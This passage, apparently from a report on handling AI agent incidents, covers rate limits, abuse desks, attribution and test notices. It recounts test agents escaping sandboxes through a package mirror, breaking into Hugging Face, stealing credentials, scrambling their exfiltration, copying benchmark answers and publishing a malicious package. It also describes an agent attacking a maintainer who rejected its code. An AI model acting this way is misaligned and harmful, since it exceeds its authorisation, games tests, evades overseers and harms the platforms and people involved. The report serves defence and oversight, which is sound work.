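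To apply a limit to an operator, the platform needs to identify that operator's requests, which it can do if they are signed. An unverified name isn't enough, since a stranger could send requests under a developer's name and use up its quota. The draft by Polli and colleagues includes a partition key, a field that identifies to the client which quota a request has used. A platform could give each operator one partition and, if the operator also sends run codes, set a smaller limit for each run. The smaller limit would stop one user's faulty agent from using up the quota shared by everyone on the same hosted product.

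### Dividing one budget among many runs

A platform can refuse excess requests, but it can't decide which of a developer's runs should use the requests it allows. The developer has to make that choice at its outbound gateway.

Suppose hub.example allows a lab 100 requests a second, and the lab has 1,000 runs. 900 of the runs need only one request every 20 seconds, while the other 100 could each use one a second. An equal split would give every run 0.1 requests a second. The 900 light runs would use 45 requests a second and the 100 heavy runs would use 10, leaving 45 of the 100 unused. A better method gives the light runs the 45 they need and divides the remaining 55 among the heavy runs, which then get 0.55 requests a second each.

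The gateway can do this without knowing each run's needs in advance:

1. When a run wants to send a request, the gateway checks it against a limit for that run, for example two requests a second.
2. The gateway then takes a token from a bucket that all runs share for that platform. If the bucket is empty, the request waits. The gateway serves the waiting runs in turn, so a run with 500 requests in the queue does not hold up the others.
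3. After each response, the gateway reads the rate-limit headers. If the platform reports 300 requests left for the next 60 seconds, the gateway slows the whole fleet to five a second.
4. If the platform refuses a request with code 429, the gateway holds back every run's requests to that platform until the waiting time is over, then raises the rate gradually.

With this arrangement, one refusal slows 1,000 agents that would otherwise each have to be refused separately. A developer with gateways in several data centres needs a shared request count or a fixed part of the budget for each gateway. If four gateways each allow the full 100 requests a second, the platform can receive 400.

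### Lower limits for writes

A read uses some of the platform's computing power. A write can use much more, and may also create work for people. According to GitHub, a single pull request can involve file storage, automated tests, search, notifications and several databases. Partly for this reason, GitHub counts most requests that change something as five points and most reads as one, and its main API allows up to 900 points a minute. A client can therefore make up to 900 reads or 180 writes a minute, and the limits on creating content are lower still.

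Even those limits allow far more than people can handle. If a maintainer spends ten minutes reviewing each pull request, six will fill an hour, and GitHub generally lets one account create 500 items in that time. Adding servers does not give the maintainer more time for review. Hiller (2026), in *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead*, summarises a GitHub report from February that describes low-quality AI-generated pull requests taking up maintainers' time without adding value.

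A developer can protect maintainers by limiting how many of its agents' pull requests may be open in one project at a time. With a limit of two, its agents could submit a third only after someone had accepted or closed one of the first two. Unlike an hourly limit, this would tie the pace of submissions to how fast the project's maintainers work.

Even one write to a package registry may be too many. Anthropic's agent put its malicious package on PyPI with a single upload, which any limit above zero would have allowed. Test runs should therefore not be able to publish packages unless a person approves an exception. New repositories and accounts are less dangerous, but an agent can use them to store stolen data or hide its traffic, so a run should get only as many as its task needs.

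Retrying a write is also riskier than retrying a read. If a connection fails after an agent submits a comment, the agent can't tell whether the platform received it, and trying again may post the comment twice. An IETF draft by Jena and Dalal, listed in *Building Blocks for HTTP APIs (httpapi) Internet Drafts*, addresses this with an `Idempotency-Key` header. The client sends the same key with each attempt so the server can recognise a repeat and avoid repeating the action. On platforms that don't support such a key, an agent should check whether its first attempt worked before retrying.

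### What developers can do themselves

#### Caches, mirrors and bulk downloads

Developers can reduce the load their agents place on a platform by keeping local copies of files the agents request repeatedly. If 1,000 runs each install the same 200 packages, the registry serves 200,000 downloads without a local mirror and 200 with one. The reduction is largest in training and testing, where many runs start from identical conditions.

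Agents can get out through a mirror, as they did at OpenAI, so the developer has to keep the mirror's software up to date and let it connect only to the registries it copies. The mirror also has to stop supplying packages that those registries remove. A mirror that had copied the malicious package before PyPI removed it could have kept supplying it to every new run.

Some platforms offer bulk data so that clients don't need to crawl. The Rust registry publishes a copy of most of its database every 24 hours. In the forum thread *A better way to scrape crates.io*, a user planned to collect details of 1.6 million package versions at two requests a second, which would have taken over nine days. Another user pointed to the published copy, which includes everything public in the database, though the packages themselves would still have to be downloaded one by one. An agent is unlikely to ask in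 a forum first, so its operator should check for bulk data before starting a large job.

#### Timing and payment

Developers can schedule large jobs for quiet hours. Two of GitHub's August outages began at traffic peaks, when even a small increase in load can do harm. Jobs should also start at random times, because thousands of scheduled tasks that all begin on the hour create another peak.

Payment is another option for heavy users. Hugging Face allows each member of its largest enterprise plan ten times as many API requests as a free account. *Rate limiting the right way* (2025) describes how Ecosyste.ms, a smaller service that provides data on open-source software, plans to raise revenue for its hosting costs while supporting research and non-commercial users. Payment covers a platform's servers but not the time of the volunteers who review changes, so paying customers still need limits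 on writes.

Some services reward clients that identify themselves. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, puts them in a "polite pool" with higher rate limits. *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits* lists the pool's limits as ten single-record requests a second and three simultaneous requests, compared with five and one for the public. Ecosyste.ms gives more consistent response times to clients that supply an email address, which its staff can use if they need to slow or block a client. A model hub could offer similar benefits to operators that sign their requests and publish a contact who answers.

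#### Automatic stops

A circuit breaker is software that reduces or stops traffic when it detects signs of trouble. GitHub didn't have one on 26 August, when a burst of activity overloaded a database behind its automation service, GitHub Actions. Staff had to reduce incoming work by hand, and GitHub (2026) reports that they first set the limit slightly too high to protect the database fully. The company now plans to add an automatic circuit breaker.

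Operators can install a circuit breaker on their side too. The gateway could stop all traffic to a platform if more than 5% of requests fail within a minute, or if responses take twice as long as usual. After a pause, it would send a few test requests and return to normal speed only if they succeeded. The exact thresholds matter less than making the stop automatic, because 1,000 agents each sending one request a second would make 300,000 requests in the five minutes it might take someone to read an alert.

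Automatic limits can also do harm if they are set wrongly. On 27 March, GitHub mistakenly applied a configuration meant for staff testing to ordinary Copilot users. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) reports that the mistake affected 32% of active users on the free plan and 66% on the most expensive individual plan over about two and a half hours. A platform can reduce this risk by first running a new limit in a mode that only records which requests it would have refused.

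### Slow intrusions and borrowed accounts

Rate limits would have done little to stop the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents took roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 12 every five minutes. Even if all of them had been API requests from one free account, they would have averaged little more than 1% of its limit. The actions probably came in bursts, and many took place inside Hugging Face's own network, where the public limits don't apply. But an intruder who can take a few days can stay below almost any limit that ordinary customers would accept.

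Stolen accounts weaken the limits further. An agent with six stolen tokens has six quotas, and the platform counts its requests against the people whose tokens it took. If one of those people belongs to an enterprise organisation, the agent gets the higher limit that the organisation pays for. The agent may also use up a victim's quota, which stops the victim's own software from working. Tor, which AISI's agent used, also makes limits on IP addresses less useful.

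Checks on what a token does, such as a confirmation before its first write, are more likely to catch such an agent. Limits would have been more useful against the many queries that OpenAI's agents sent to Wikimedia, depending on how quickly the agents sent them.

Some activity is visible only to the operator. When Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets, each target may have received just a few requests, too few for its owner to notice. A gateway that handles all of a run's traffic could limit the run to, for example, 50 different sites and alert staff when the run reaches that limit.

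## Abuse desks and checking whose agent it is

When a platform's own limits and blocks fail to stop an agent, the platform needs to reach someone who can end the run. Internet companies have published complaint addresses since the 1990s, but these were meant for spam and hacked machines, and they often lead to the wrong company when the problem is an agent.

### How a complaint finds its target

*Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997) set the convention that an organisation takes complaints about bad behaviour at `abuse@` followed by its domain name. The address has to work at the main domain even if the complaint concerns a customer's machine, so someone with a complaint about shell1.company.com can write to abuse@company.com without knowing who rents that machine.

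The victim often has only an IP address. Five regional registries record which organisation holds each block of addresses, and the public record usually includes an abuse contact. That contact is for the address holder, who may be several steps away from the agent's operator. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal. A lookup of the sandbox's address would have led to Modal or to whichever company rents machines to Modal. Either could have passed the complaint to the customer, who had not started the agents and may not have known whose they were.

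*A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Foudil and Shafranovich, defines a newer convention called security.txt. A company publishes this file at a fixed path on its website. It must contain at least one contact and an expiry date, preferably less than a year away, so that people don't rely on old details. Unlike an abuse address, the file covers only the exact domain that serves it.

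Foudil and Shafranovich intend the file for vulnerability reports and advise against using it during an intrusion, because an intruder who controls the website can change the contact and receive the reports. This is a practical concern with agents, since OpenAI says its agents held every type of token for Hugging Face's internal messaging system by 12 July. Companies discussing an intrusion should use a channel the intruder can't access, such as phone numbers they exchanged earlier.

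Large networks receive too many complaints to read each one, so senders use standard formats that let software sort them. A report in the Abuse Reporting Format (ARF) has three parts. Abusix, a network-security company, describes them as an explanation for people, a few fields for software, and the evidence, such as a spam email. The extended version, XARF, covers other kinds of abuse, including attacks on logins. Abusix helped develop it and lists government response teams, internet providers and cloud companies among its users. XARF's maintainers archived version 3 on 16 June 2026 and direct new users to version 4.

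A XARF report gives the time, the source address, the type of abuse, and separate contacts for the victim and the sender of the report, so that a service can report on a victim's behalf. None of its core fields cover agents, but a report can carry extra fields, so platforms and developers could add a run code without inventing another format.

### From complaint to reply

Suppose a hosting company receives a complaint that a machine at one of its addresses has been guessing passwords at hub.example. Its abuse desk would typically handle the complaint in five steps:

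1. **Receipt.** Software gives the complaint a ticket number, attaches it to any open ticket about the same address and sends an acknowledgement. Crocker recommends acknowledgements but warns that two automatic systems can end up answering each other indefinitely.
2. **Authentication.** Staff check that the email came from hub.example and that the log entries are plausible. They also confirm that the company held the address at the time.
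3. **Tracing.** They look up which customer was using the address. If several customers shared it, they also need the port number, which distinguishes simultaneous connections from one address.
4. **Action.** They warn the customer, restrict the machine or close the account.
5. **Reply.** They tell hub.example what they did, usually without naming the customer.

An agent leaves an abuse desk much less time to respond. In July, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. Staff who check the desk's mail the next morning would have missed all of it. A developer's abuse desk therefore needs someone on call who can pause a run before anyone finishes tracing it.

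Pausing a run is better than deleting it, because its files may be the best evidence. When OpenAI took its compromised package mirror offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage, which could easily have been lost in the rebuild.

### What a platform sends and what a developer keeps

A complaint is useful only if the developer can search its own records for what the platform saw.

| The platform sends | The developer needs to have kept |
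| --- | --- |
| First and last times, in UTC and to the second | Gateway logs from synchronised clocks |
| Source addresses and ports | Which run used each address and port, and when |
| Accounts the agent used or created | Account names in each run's requests |
| The run code and key address from signed requests | A list linking codes to runs |
| Hostnames, file names and outside services the intruder used | A searchable list of internal hostnames and outside destinations |
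| Hashes of stolen credentials | Hashes of the credentials each run handled |

A hash is a fixed-length code computed from text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly recover a long random token from its hash. A platform can therefore send hashes of its stolen tokens, and the developer can compare them with its own list, without either company emailing a working credential. Short passwords need more care, because the recipient could hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match. For those, the two companies can use a keyed hash such as HMAC, with a key they agree on for the case and destroy afterwards. This protects the passwords from outsiders, but not from the other company.

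A developer can build its list by scanning run records for text that looks like a token and storing only the hash. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents posted 14 working Hugging Face tokens on the message board the agents had made. A scanner covering the board could have recorded all 14 that day, and finding 14 tokens for another company's service would have justified an alert by itself.

The scan has to cover the agent's commands as well as its network traffic. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes how the agents compressed and scrambled what they sent. A simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the key. The developer has an advantage because it can record what the agent wrote before the agent scrambled it.

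#### How long logs must last

The 2026 cases give a rough minimum for how long developers should keep logs. Wikimedia's findings became public 148 days after the first edits by OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 90 days, it could not have checked those edits against its own runs. Anthropic might also have lost the logs of its earliest incident, depending on when in April it happened. Keeping logs for 180 days would have covered both cases, though Wikimedia's by only about a month.

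A year is a safer retention period for a short index of each request's time, destination, source address and run code. If 1,000 agents each send one request a second and each index entry takes 200 bytes, the index grows by about 17 gigabytes a day, or 6.3 terabytes a year. Storing that is a small expense for a company that trains AI models. Full transcripts are larger and more sensitive, so a developer may want to delete them sooner, but it should suspend deletion for any run that a complaint might concern. The platform also has to keep its own logs so that it has records to send.

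### Asking "is this yours?"

Companies that hire security testers to break into their systems often tell only a few of their own staff. If other staff notice an intruder, they need to know whether it is a tester or a criminal. They ask a contact who knows about the test, and the contact passes the times, addresses and file hashes to the testers, who check them against their own logs. This process, called deconfliction, works because testers record what they do and someone agreed before the test to answer such questions.

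Deconfliction can fail when a test affects parties other than the testers' client. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired two testers to try to enter courthouses, and the sheriff of Dallas County arrested them in one of them. The testers had a letter of authorisation from the state, but the county did not know about the test.

A platform could also ask a developer, "Is this your agent?" Defenders who hear "yes" during an authorised test can relax, but a platform that never agreed to a test learns from the same answer that the break-in is real and that the developer can end it.

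The question can be short: the items in the table above, whether the activity is continuing, and a phone number. The developer should have to give one of four answers:

- **Yes.** The records match, and the developer has paused the run at a stated time.
- **Possibly.** Some details match, and the developer will report again by a stated time.
- **No match.** The developer names the records it searched and the period they cover.
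- **Cannot tell.** The activity may come from a customer's system or from downloaded weights, where the developer has no logs of the agent's actions.

The third answer needs the detail about records because a search can easily miss something. An OpenAI employee who searched only the approved routes out of the research network in July could honestly have answered that nothing matched, because the agents had gotten out through the package mirror.

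A developer should treat a platform's question about whose agent it is as a security alert, with the same 30-minute limit OpenAI now sets for alerts from its own monitors. OpenAI's plan for handling misbehaving agents lists only automated monitoring and employees as sources of reports. Adding questions from platforms would be a small change, and it would get a Hugging Face investigator's evidence to the people who can stop a run.

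A platform that doesn't know whose agent it has found could ask several developers at once, which is practical because there are so few. But each would learn that the platform had been attacked, which the platform may not want competitors or suppliers to know. A national computer emergency response team could forward the hashes without naming the platform, though this would add some delay.

### How much time the question could have saved in July

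Three pieces of evidence eventually linked the two investigations. Only the hostname of OpenAI's package mirror pointed to a particular company, assuming an outsider could recognise it. Hugging Face could have asked Organization 1 earlier about the account where the agents kept their files, even without suspecting OpenAI.

The credentials gave the strongest confirmation. Willison points out the irony that OpenAI discovered its role by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. How much a match proves depends on where the credential came from. Anyone could have found the 14 tokens in a public dataset, so another attacker might have had them. A secret from inside Hugging Face's production systems is much stronger evidence, although the agents left some of these secrets in public files too.

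According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access. So Hugging Face was responding to the attack a week before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. The table assumes that OpenAI would have needed 24 hours to find that link and stop the tests, roughly as long as it took after its own alert on 19 July.

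| Question reaches OpenAI | Tests stop | Earlier than the actual connection on 20 July by | Likely benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 July, 14:14 | 14 July, 14:14 | About 6 days | Stolen material stays public for less time; no further break-in at OpenAI |
| 17 July, 12:00 | 18 July, 12:00 | About 2 days | No further break-in at OpenAI |

Asking either question would have come too late to protect Hugging Face's systems, where the agents had already finished. It would mainly have helped OpenAI. At 14:43 on 19 July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's own cloud storage for passwords and keys. Even in the later case, the tests would have stopped almost 27 hours before that.

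To limit the damage at Hugging Face, someone would have had to ask during the attack whose agents were responsible. The agents took about 5,000 of their 17,600 actions on 12 and 13 July, including downloading four private code repositories. If the answer had led someone to stop the runs by the end of 11 July, that would have prevented these actions. But Hugging Face wasn't ready to ask, because nobody had yet put together the warnings from its security tools.

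These estimates assume that Hugging Face had found the hostname or the shared account by the time it asked, and that it chose to ask OpenAI. They also assume that the question reached staff who could search the research logs, and that OpenAI would have shut down the whole test rather than a single run. The first assumption is the least certain, because neither company has published when Hugging Face found those clues. The OpenAI staff who wrote to Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July may also have lacked access to the test records.

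### Whether recipients act on reports

Researchers have measured what happens after someone reports a hacked or vulnerable system. Their results support writing detailed reports and expecting many to go unanswered.

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) sent reports about websites that were spreading malware. Within 16 days, 62% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 45% of those with no report. Reports with minimal detail had about the same effect as no report. A second report from another source didn't help either.

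Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) found in *You've Got Vulnerability* that detailed messages sent directly to the contacts in the address registries worked better than messages sent through national response teams. Most of the people they contacted still took no action, and reminders did not improve the result. The better results from direct contact are a reason not to route every question about an agent through a national team when the platform already knows which developer to ask.

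In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, but only 2,064 (5.8%) reached a recipient. When an owner read the report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. The lack of a working address was therefore a bigger obstacle than owners' unwillingness to act.

The sender's reputation may matter less than expected. In *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016) reported infected websites as an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports increased cleanup, but the researchers found no evidence that reports from the better-known senders were more effective. If the same is true of developers' abuse desks, a report from a volunteer maintainer with good logs should be as effective as one from a large company.

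The way customers are notified can greatly affect whether a problem gets fixed. A later study by Cetin and colleagues, *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), followed an internet provider's customers with infected devices. Emails alone had no observable effect. When the provider also restricted the customer's connection to a page explaining the problem, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. A developer that can pause a run has the same kind of power as that provider, while one that only forwards a complaint to an API customer is like a provider that only sends emails.

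All of these studies concern large numbers of small website owners, hosts and households. A few AI companies with security teams should respond more often than these groups, but nobody has published response rates for complaints about agents.

### Contacts at the developers

The contacts developers publish are mainly for crawlers. Anthropic has put an email address, claudebot@anthropic.com, in its crawler's User-Agent string, and ByteDance has done the same for Bytespider. OpenAI's strings link to a web page about each of its bots. These are reasonable places to report a crawler that ignores robots.txt or sends too many requests.

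None of them helps with an agent that has escaped from a test, because such an agent sends no crawler string. Companies also accept reports of vulnerabilities in their own products, but an intrusion on someone else's platform isn't one. In its July account of its incidents, Anthropic promises closer monitoring and stricter checks on testing partners, but gives no address where a platform could ask whether an agent was Anthropic's.

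Even before developers set up abuse desks, a platform can write to the main developers' security teams, ask who would answer at a weekend if it needed to know whether an agent was theirs, and keep the phone numbers. If nobody replies, the platform will learn that before an emergency.

### An agent nobody claimed

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) identified the account as an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for autonomous agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code. The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post attacking him by name.

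In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that he knew the agent's account, blog and full public GitHub history, but nothing in them identified its operator. He and a reader used the history to reconstruct the agent's schedule. It had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post about him eight hours in. It kept submitting code to other projects while he looked for its owner. A comment from the agent's account did not help, because it contained both a reference to an operator's guidance and a claim that the agent had deployed itself.

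He eventually asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. To prevent false claims, he asked the owner to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A platform could use this test whenever someone claims to speak for an agent, since an impostor might make that claim to get the evidence.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. By then the agent had kept running for six days after the post. The operator told Shambaugh that it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. They had also told the agent to answer comments without consulting them. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut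 the agent down, and the account stopped posting.

Even a perfect abuse desk at one of the model companies would have had only part of the record, and Shambaugh had no way of knowing which companies to ask. GitHub was better placed because it had the account's registration details and a log of everything the agent did there. It could have forwarded a message to the account's owner without revealing who that was, and suspended the account if nobody answered within a set time, such as a day. That would have spared Shambaugh a public search, though it would not have taken down a blog hosted elsewhere or stopped the agent from using another service.

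Before anyone claimed the agent, Shambaugh wrote that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it. In a later post, Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents and tracing them to their owners, which platforms would have to enforce. A forwarding service would meet part of that demand while letting operators stay anonymous to the public. The service also wouldn't need to settle whether anyone had told the agent to write the post. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, but the operator was the right person to contact in all three cases.

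### False reports, floods and reluctance to answer

Someone could send a developer fake logs to get a competitor's agent stopped. The developer can reduce the damage by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. A plausible report is enough to pause one run for an hour, but closing a customer's account should require a match in the developer's own records. If the agent signs its requests and the platform includes the signed headers in its report, the developer can check them with its own public key. A forger can't produce those headers without having received a real request, but the signature authenticates only the parts of the request it covers.

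Crocker warned in 1997 that standard addresses would make it easier to flood a mailbox with junk, but honest complaints can flood it too. Abusix's *XARF Use Cases* describes automatic reports from Fail2Ban, a program that detects repeated failed logins. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets, which could have triggered thousands of such reports if the targets had run similar software. The abuse desk can merge reports that share a run code or source address into one ticket. It should still count how many separate organisations have complained, since 500 reports from 500 organisations are more worrying than 500 from one badly configured server.

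Privacy limits what each side should tell the other. A developer can confirm that it has stopped a customer's agent without naming the customer, and leave any request for the name to the legal process. The platform can hash its users' names before asking about accounts an agent may have entered. The developer should use the details in the platform's question only to find the agent's run, and should not keep them for training or sales.

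The hardest problem may be getting developers to confirm that an agent is theirs. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the case would raise questions about liability. A company's lawyers may therefore want to review any confirmation, which could take days. Developers and platforms can agree on the wording in advance. "Our records match, and we paused the run at 15:20 UTC" states two facts without addressing who was at fault. The developer's security staff should be able to send it without waiting for approval.

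Developers also have a selfish reason to answer quickly, because an agent that has broken into someone else's systems may still be uncontained in their own. OpenAI's agents took the 956 secrets two days after OpenAI first wrote to Hugging Face.

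## Giving a platform notice before tests and after incidents

An operator can save a platform from having to search for an agent's owner by contacting the platform before a test that might reach it, or as soon as the operator learns that an agent has done something there.

### What penetration testers and cloud providers do

Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, under written rules of engagement that the owner agrees to before the test begins. The rules usually list the targets, the permitted methods, the dates, the addresses the attacks will come from, and someone on each side who can stop the test. They also cover how testers must handle any data they obtain.

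Advance notice only helps a platform recognise a stray agent sooner and reach someone who can stop it. It doesn't make a break-in acceptable, because a platform that an agent happens to reach hasn't agreed to anything.

Cloud providers are in a closer position, because their customers run tests on hardware the provider owns. Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for penetration tests on its Azure cloud in 2017, and Amazon dropped the requirement for a list of common services in 2019. These companies, two of the largest recipients of advance notices, now let customers attack the machines they rent without telling the provider, as long as the tests don't affect other customers. Both keep special rules for simulated floods of traffic, which could disrupt those customers.

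The practices Anthropic has asked its testing partners to adopt are the closest equivalent to rules of engagement for AI agents. Anthropic wants every prompt to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits, and to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because its earlier prompts had told agents they had no internet access when they did. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its scope. They could also decide then whether to notify any platform about the test.

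### Which agent tests warrant advance notice

How much a platform needs to know depends on what the agents are likely to do there.

| Type of test | What the operator should arrange with platforms |
| --- | --- |
| Sealed environment without internet access | A standing emergency contact, with no notice of individual tests |
| Internet access for reading, normal safeguards on | The same contact, plus signed requests |
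| Internet access with safeguards reduced | One notice for each series of tests, to the platforms the agents will probably use |
| Task that requires changes on a platform | The platform's permission |

AISI's exercise in July belongs in the third row. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. GitHub is an obvious place to look for hacking tools, so AISI could have written to it beforehand. When a stranger on GitHub called an agent's code malware, GitHub's staff might then have known to phone AISI, if the complaint reached them. This would have saved three days at most. The agent also used Tor and invented identities, so its traffic would not have matched any addresses in the notice.

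Under the same rule, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have sent a notice, because both believed their tests were isolated. A standing contact is useful even when the operator is wrong about its own network.

Developers should notify platforms that store a test's answers, even if the test is sealed. OpenAI's agents guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions to their exercises. According to OpenAI, they then copied a 731 MB private CyberGym file from one user's account, along with a 16 MB private archive. OpenAI could have told Hugging Face in advance that it was running CyberGym and ExploitGym, and asked for a call if anyone broke into the datasets containing the solutions. Other companies may run these tests too, but Hugging Face's investigators would have had at least one company to contact once they saw what the intruder was copying.

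#### The cost of too many notices

Sending platforms one notice per series of tests, and none for sealed tests, would keep the number low enough for a security team to read. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs, so notifying GitHub, Hugging Face and PyPI about each one would have taken 423,018 messages. Their security teams would probably have stopped reading before a relevant notice arrived. Of the six runs in which the agent broke into real systems, only one is known to have used any of those platforms, when the agent uploaded its package to PyPI.

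Notices can also harm developers by revealing to a competitor that a new model is nearly ready. GitHub, for example, belongs to Microsoft, which trains its own models. The notice therefore shouldn't name the model, and the platform doesn't need the name to stop an agent.

#### What a useful notice says

A notice from the invented lab.example to hub.example might read:

> From 7 to 11 December we will run about 200 hacking exercises in which AI agents have internet access. They may download public files from your site. They may not log in, upload anything or run code there. Their requests come from 192.0.2.0/24 and carry signatures from tests.lab.example. Please treat anything beyond downloads as a real attack and block it. Until 18 December, a person who can stop every run will answer +1 555 0100 at any hour.

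The request to block is important because a developer should never ask a platform to let its agent through, even though penetration testers sometimes ask this of defenders. Leniency would help an agent that exceeded its scope, and it would help a criminal who copied the agent's User-Agent string. The platform should keep the notice within its security team for the same reason. The phone line stays open for a week after the test because some effects are only noticed later. If the platform replies that it doesn't want the traffic, the developer can block the site at its outbound gateway.

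### What should trigger an incident notice

An operator should send an incident notice when its agent has used a credential nobody gave it, changed something without permission, overloaded a service or broken into a system. It should do so even if it sees no harm, because it often can't judge what an account or credential is worth to the platform. How quickly it should send the notice depends on which of the four happened, and the times below are suggestions.

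| What the agent did | Example from 2026 | When to notify | What the platform needs first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read with an exposed credential | OpenAI's agent searching Hugging Face on 13 May | Within 24 hours | Which credential it was and what the agent opened |
| Wrote or changed something | The web relays of 26 May | Within a few hours | A list of everything the agent created or changed |
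| Caused excessive load | Possibly the queries to Wikimedia's data service | At once if it continues, otherwise within a day | Start and end times, source addresses and request rate |
| Compromised a system | Hugging Face from 11 July | Immediately, by phone | How the agent got in, what it took and whether it still has access |

A read with an exposed credential can be more serious than it looks, because the agent's operator may not know what else the credential opens and anyone could have found it before the agent did. This applies even when the agent does nothing but read, as in two of the four accounts OpenAI's agents entered on other services. The source of the credential matters too. In July an agent read only ten protected rows of a dataset at Hugging Face, but the case belongs in the last row of the table because the credential came from a compromised production server.

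When an agent writes to a platform, the platform has to find what the agent left behind. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents changed a private Hugging Face code repository and opened a draft pull request, which set off an automated workflow that contacted an outside address. The change never reached a release, but Hugging Face would still have had to check it, and an operator with the run's log could have pointed to it directly.

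When agents send a platform too much traffic, the operator should notify the platform if the outbound gateway showed refused requests or noticeably slower responses. If the platform handled the traffic normally, the operator can correct the request rate without sending a notice. Without a threshold, platforms would receive messages about traffic they never noticed.

### How certain the developer must be

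A developer can report that its agent holds a platform's credential without knowing how the agent got it, as OpenAI did on 20 July.

When the facts are less clear, the decision depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the agent affected the platform, *L* the cost of waiting another day if it did, and *C* the cost to the platform of checking a false report. The developer should write now if the expected cost of waiting is higher:

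pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a false report takes up 10 hours of the platform's staff time. If another day of an undetected break-in would add 500 hours of cleanup, the developer should notify the platform once the probability of a break-in exceeds 10/510, or about 2%. If the report concerns a single read and a day's delay would add 20 hours, the threshold is 10/30, or about 33%. These figures are invented, but they show why more serious reports need less certainty. Companies may be inclined to do the opposite, because the most serious reports are also the most embarrassing to get wrong.

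Hugging Face's first announcement is a good example of how to write a notice under uncertainty. The company told users to replace their tokens while it was still unsure which model had attacked it and whether the intrusion had affected customer data.

### Who sends the notice and what it contains

The operator should send the notice, because it can stop the run and usually has the best records. AISI, for example, notified GitHub even though Anthropic and OpenAI had made the models. When the incident happens at a testing partner, the developer and the partner could each assume that the other has sent the notice. Anthropic wrote to the three victims itself, although the test environments were Irregular's. Developers and testers should agree in their contracts on who will send the notice. If the agent belongs to an API customer, the customer should send it. A developer that learns of the incident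 should send its own notice if the customer hasn't done so within a day.

The first message can be short:

- what the agent took or changed, and when;
- whether the run has stopped;
- where the agent left data, accounts or software;
- what the sender doesn't know yet;
- a phone number and the time of the next update.

The third item can be urgent because stopping the run may not stop the attack. On 11 July an OpenAI agent installed a control script on Hugging Face's servers. Every five seconds the script fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, and it uploaded the results to the same dataset. If OpenAI had shut down its runs that evening, the script would have kept checking for commands. Hugging Face would have needed the dataset's name to cut the connection.

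The message shouldn't contain working credentials or guesses about the agent's motive. It also shouldn't go through the victim's internal chat. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a partial reconstruction of the attack by outside researchers, reports that agents searched the company's Slack for information about their test.

The developer should send a second message within a day, with a full list of credentials and of the objects the agent created, and should correct any errors in later messages. The platform may also need help telling its own users. AISI and GitHub together notified the people AISI's agents had contacted. According to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, AISI briefed authorities including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the activity. AISI has not published the date on which it told GitHub.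 Developers should tell the platform at least as early as they tell the government, because the platform, unlike the government, can remove a malicious pull request.

### Why a 72-hour deadline would have come too late

At 05:04 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent posted Hugging Face production credentials on the message board that OpenAI's agents used. Agents downloaded Hugging Face's private code 43 hours and 46 minutes later, at 00:50 on 13 July. A 72-hour notice deadline is common, and what it would have achieved here depends on when the 72 hours began.

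| Start of the clock | 72-hour deadline | Time after the code download |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials on the message board, 11 July, 05:04 | 14 July, 05:04 | 28 hours |
| OpenAI's internal alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 22 July, 12:03 | 9 days and 11 hours |
| OpenAI links its agents to the breach, 20 July | 23 July | About 10 days |

Real deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, as in the last two rows. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the damage, which would have met either deadline comfortably. The first row is stricter, but a company can't report an event it hasn't noticed.

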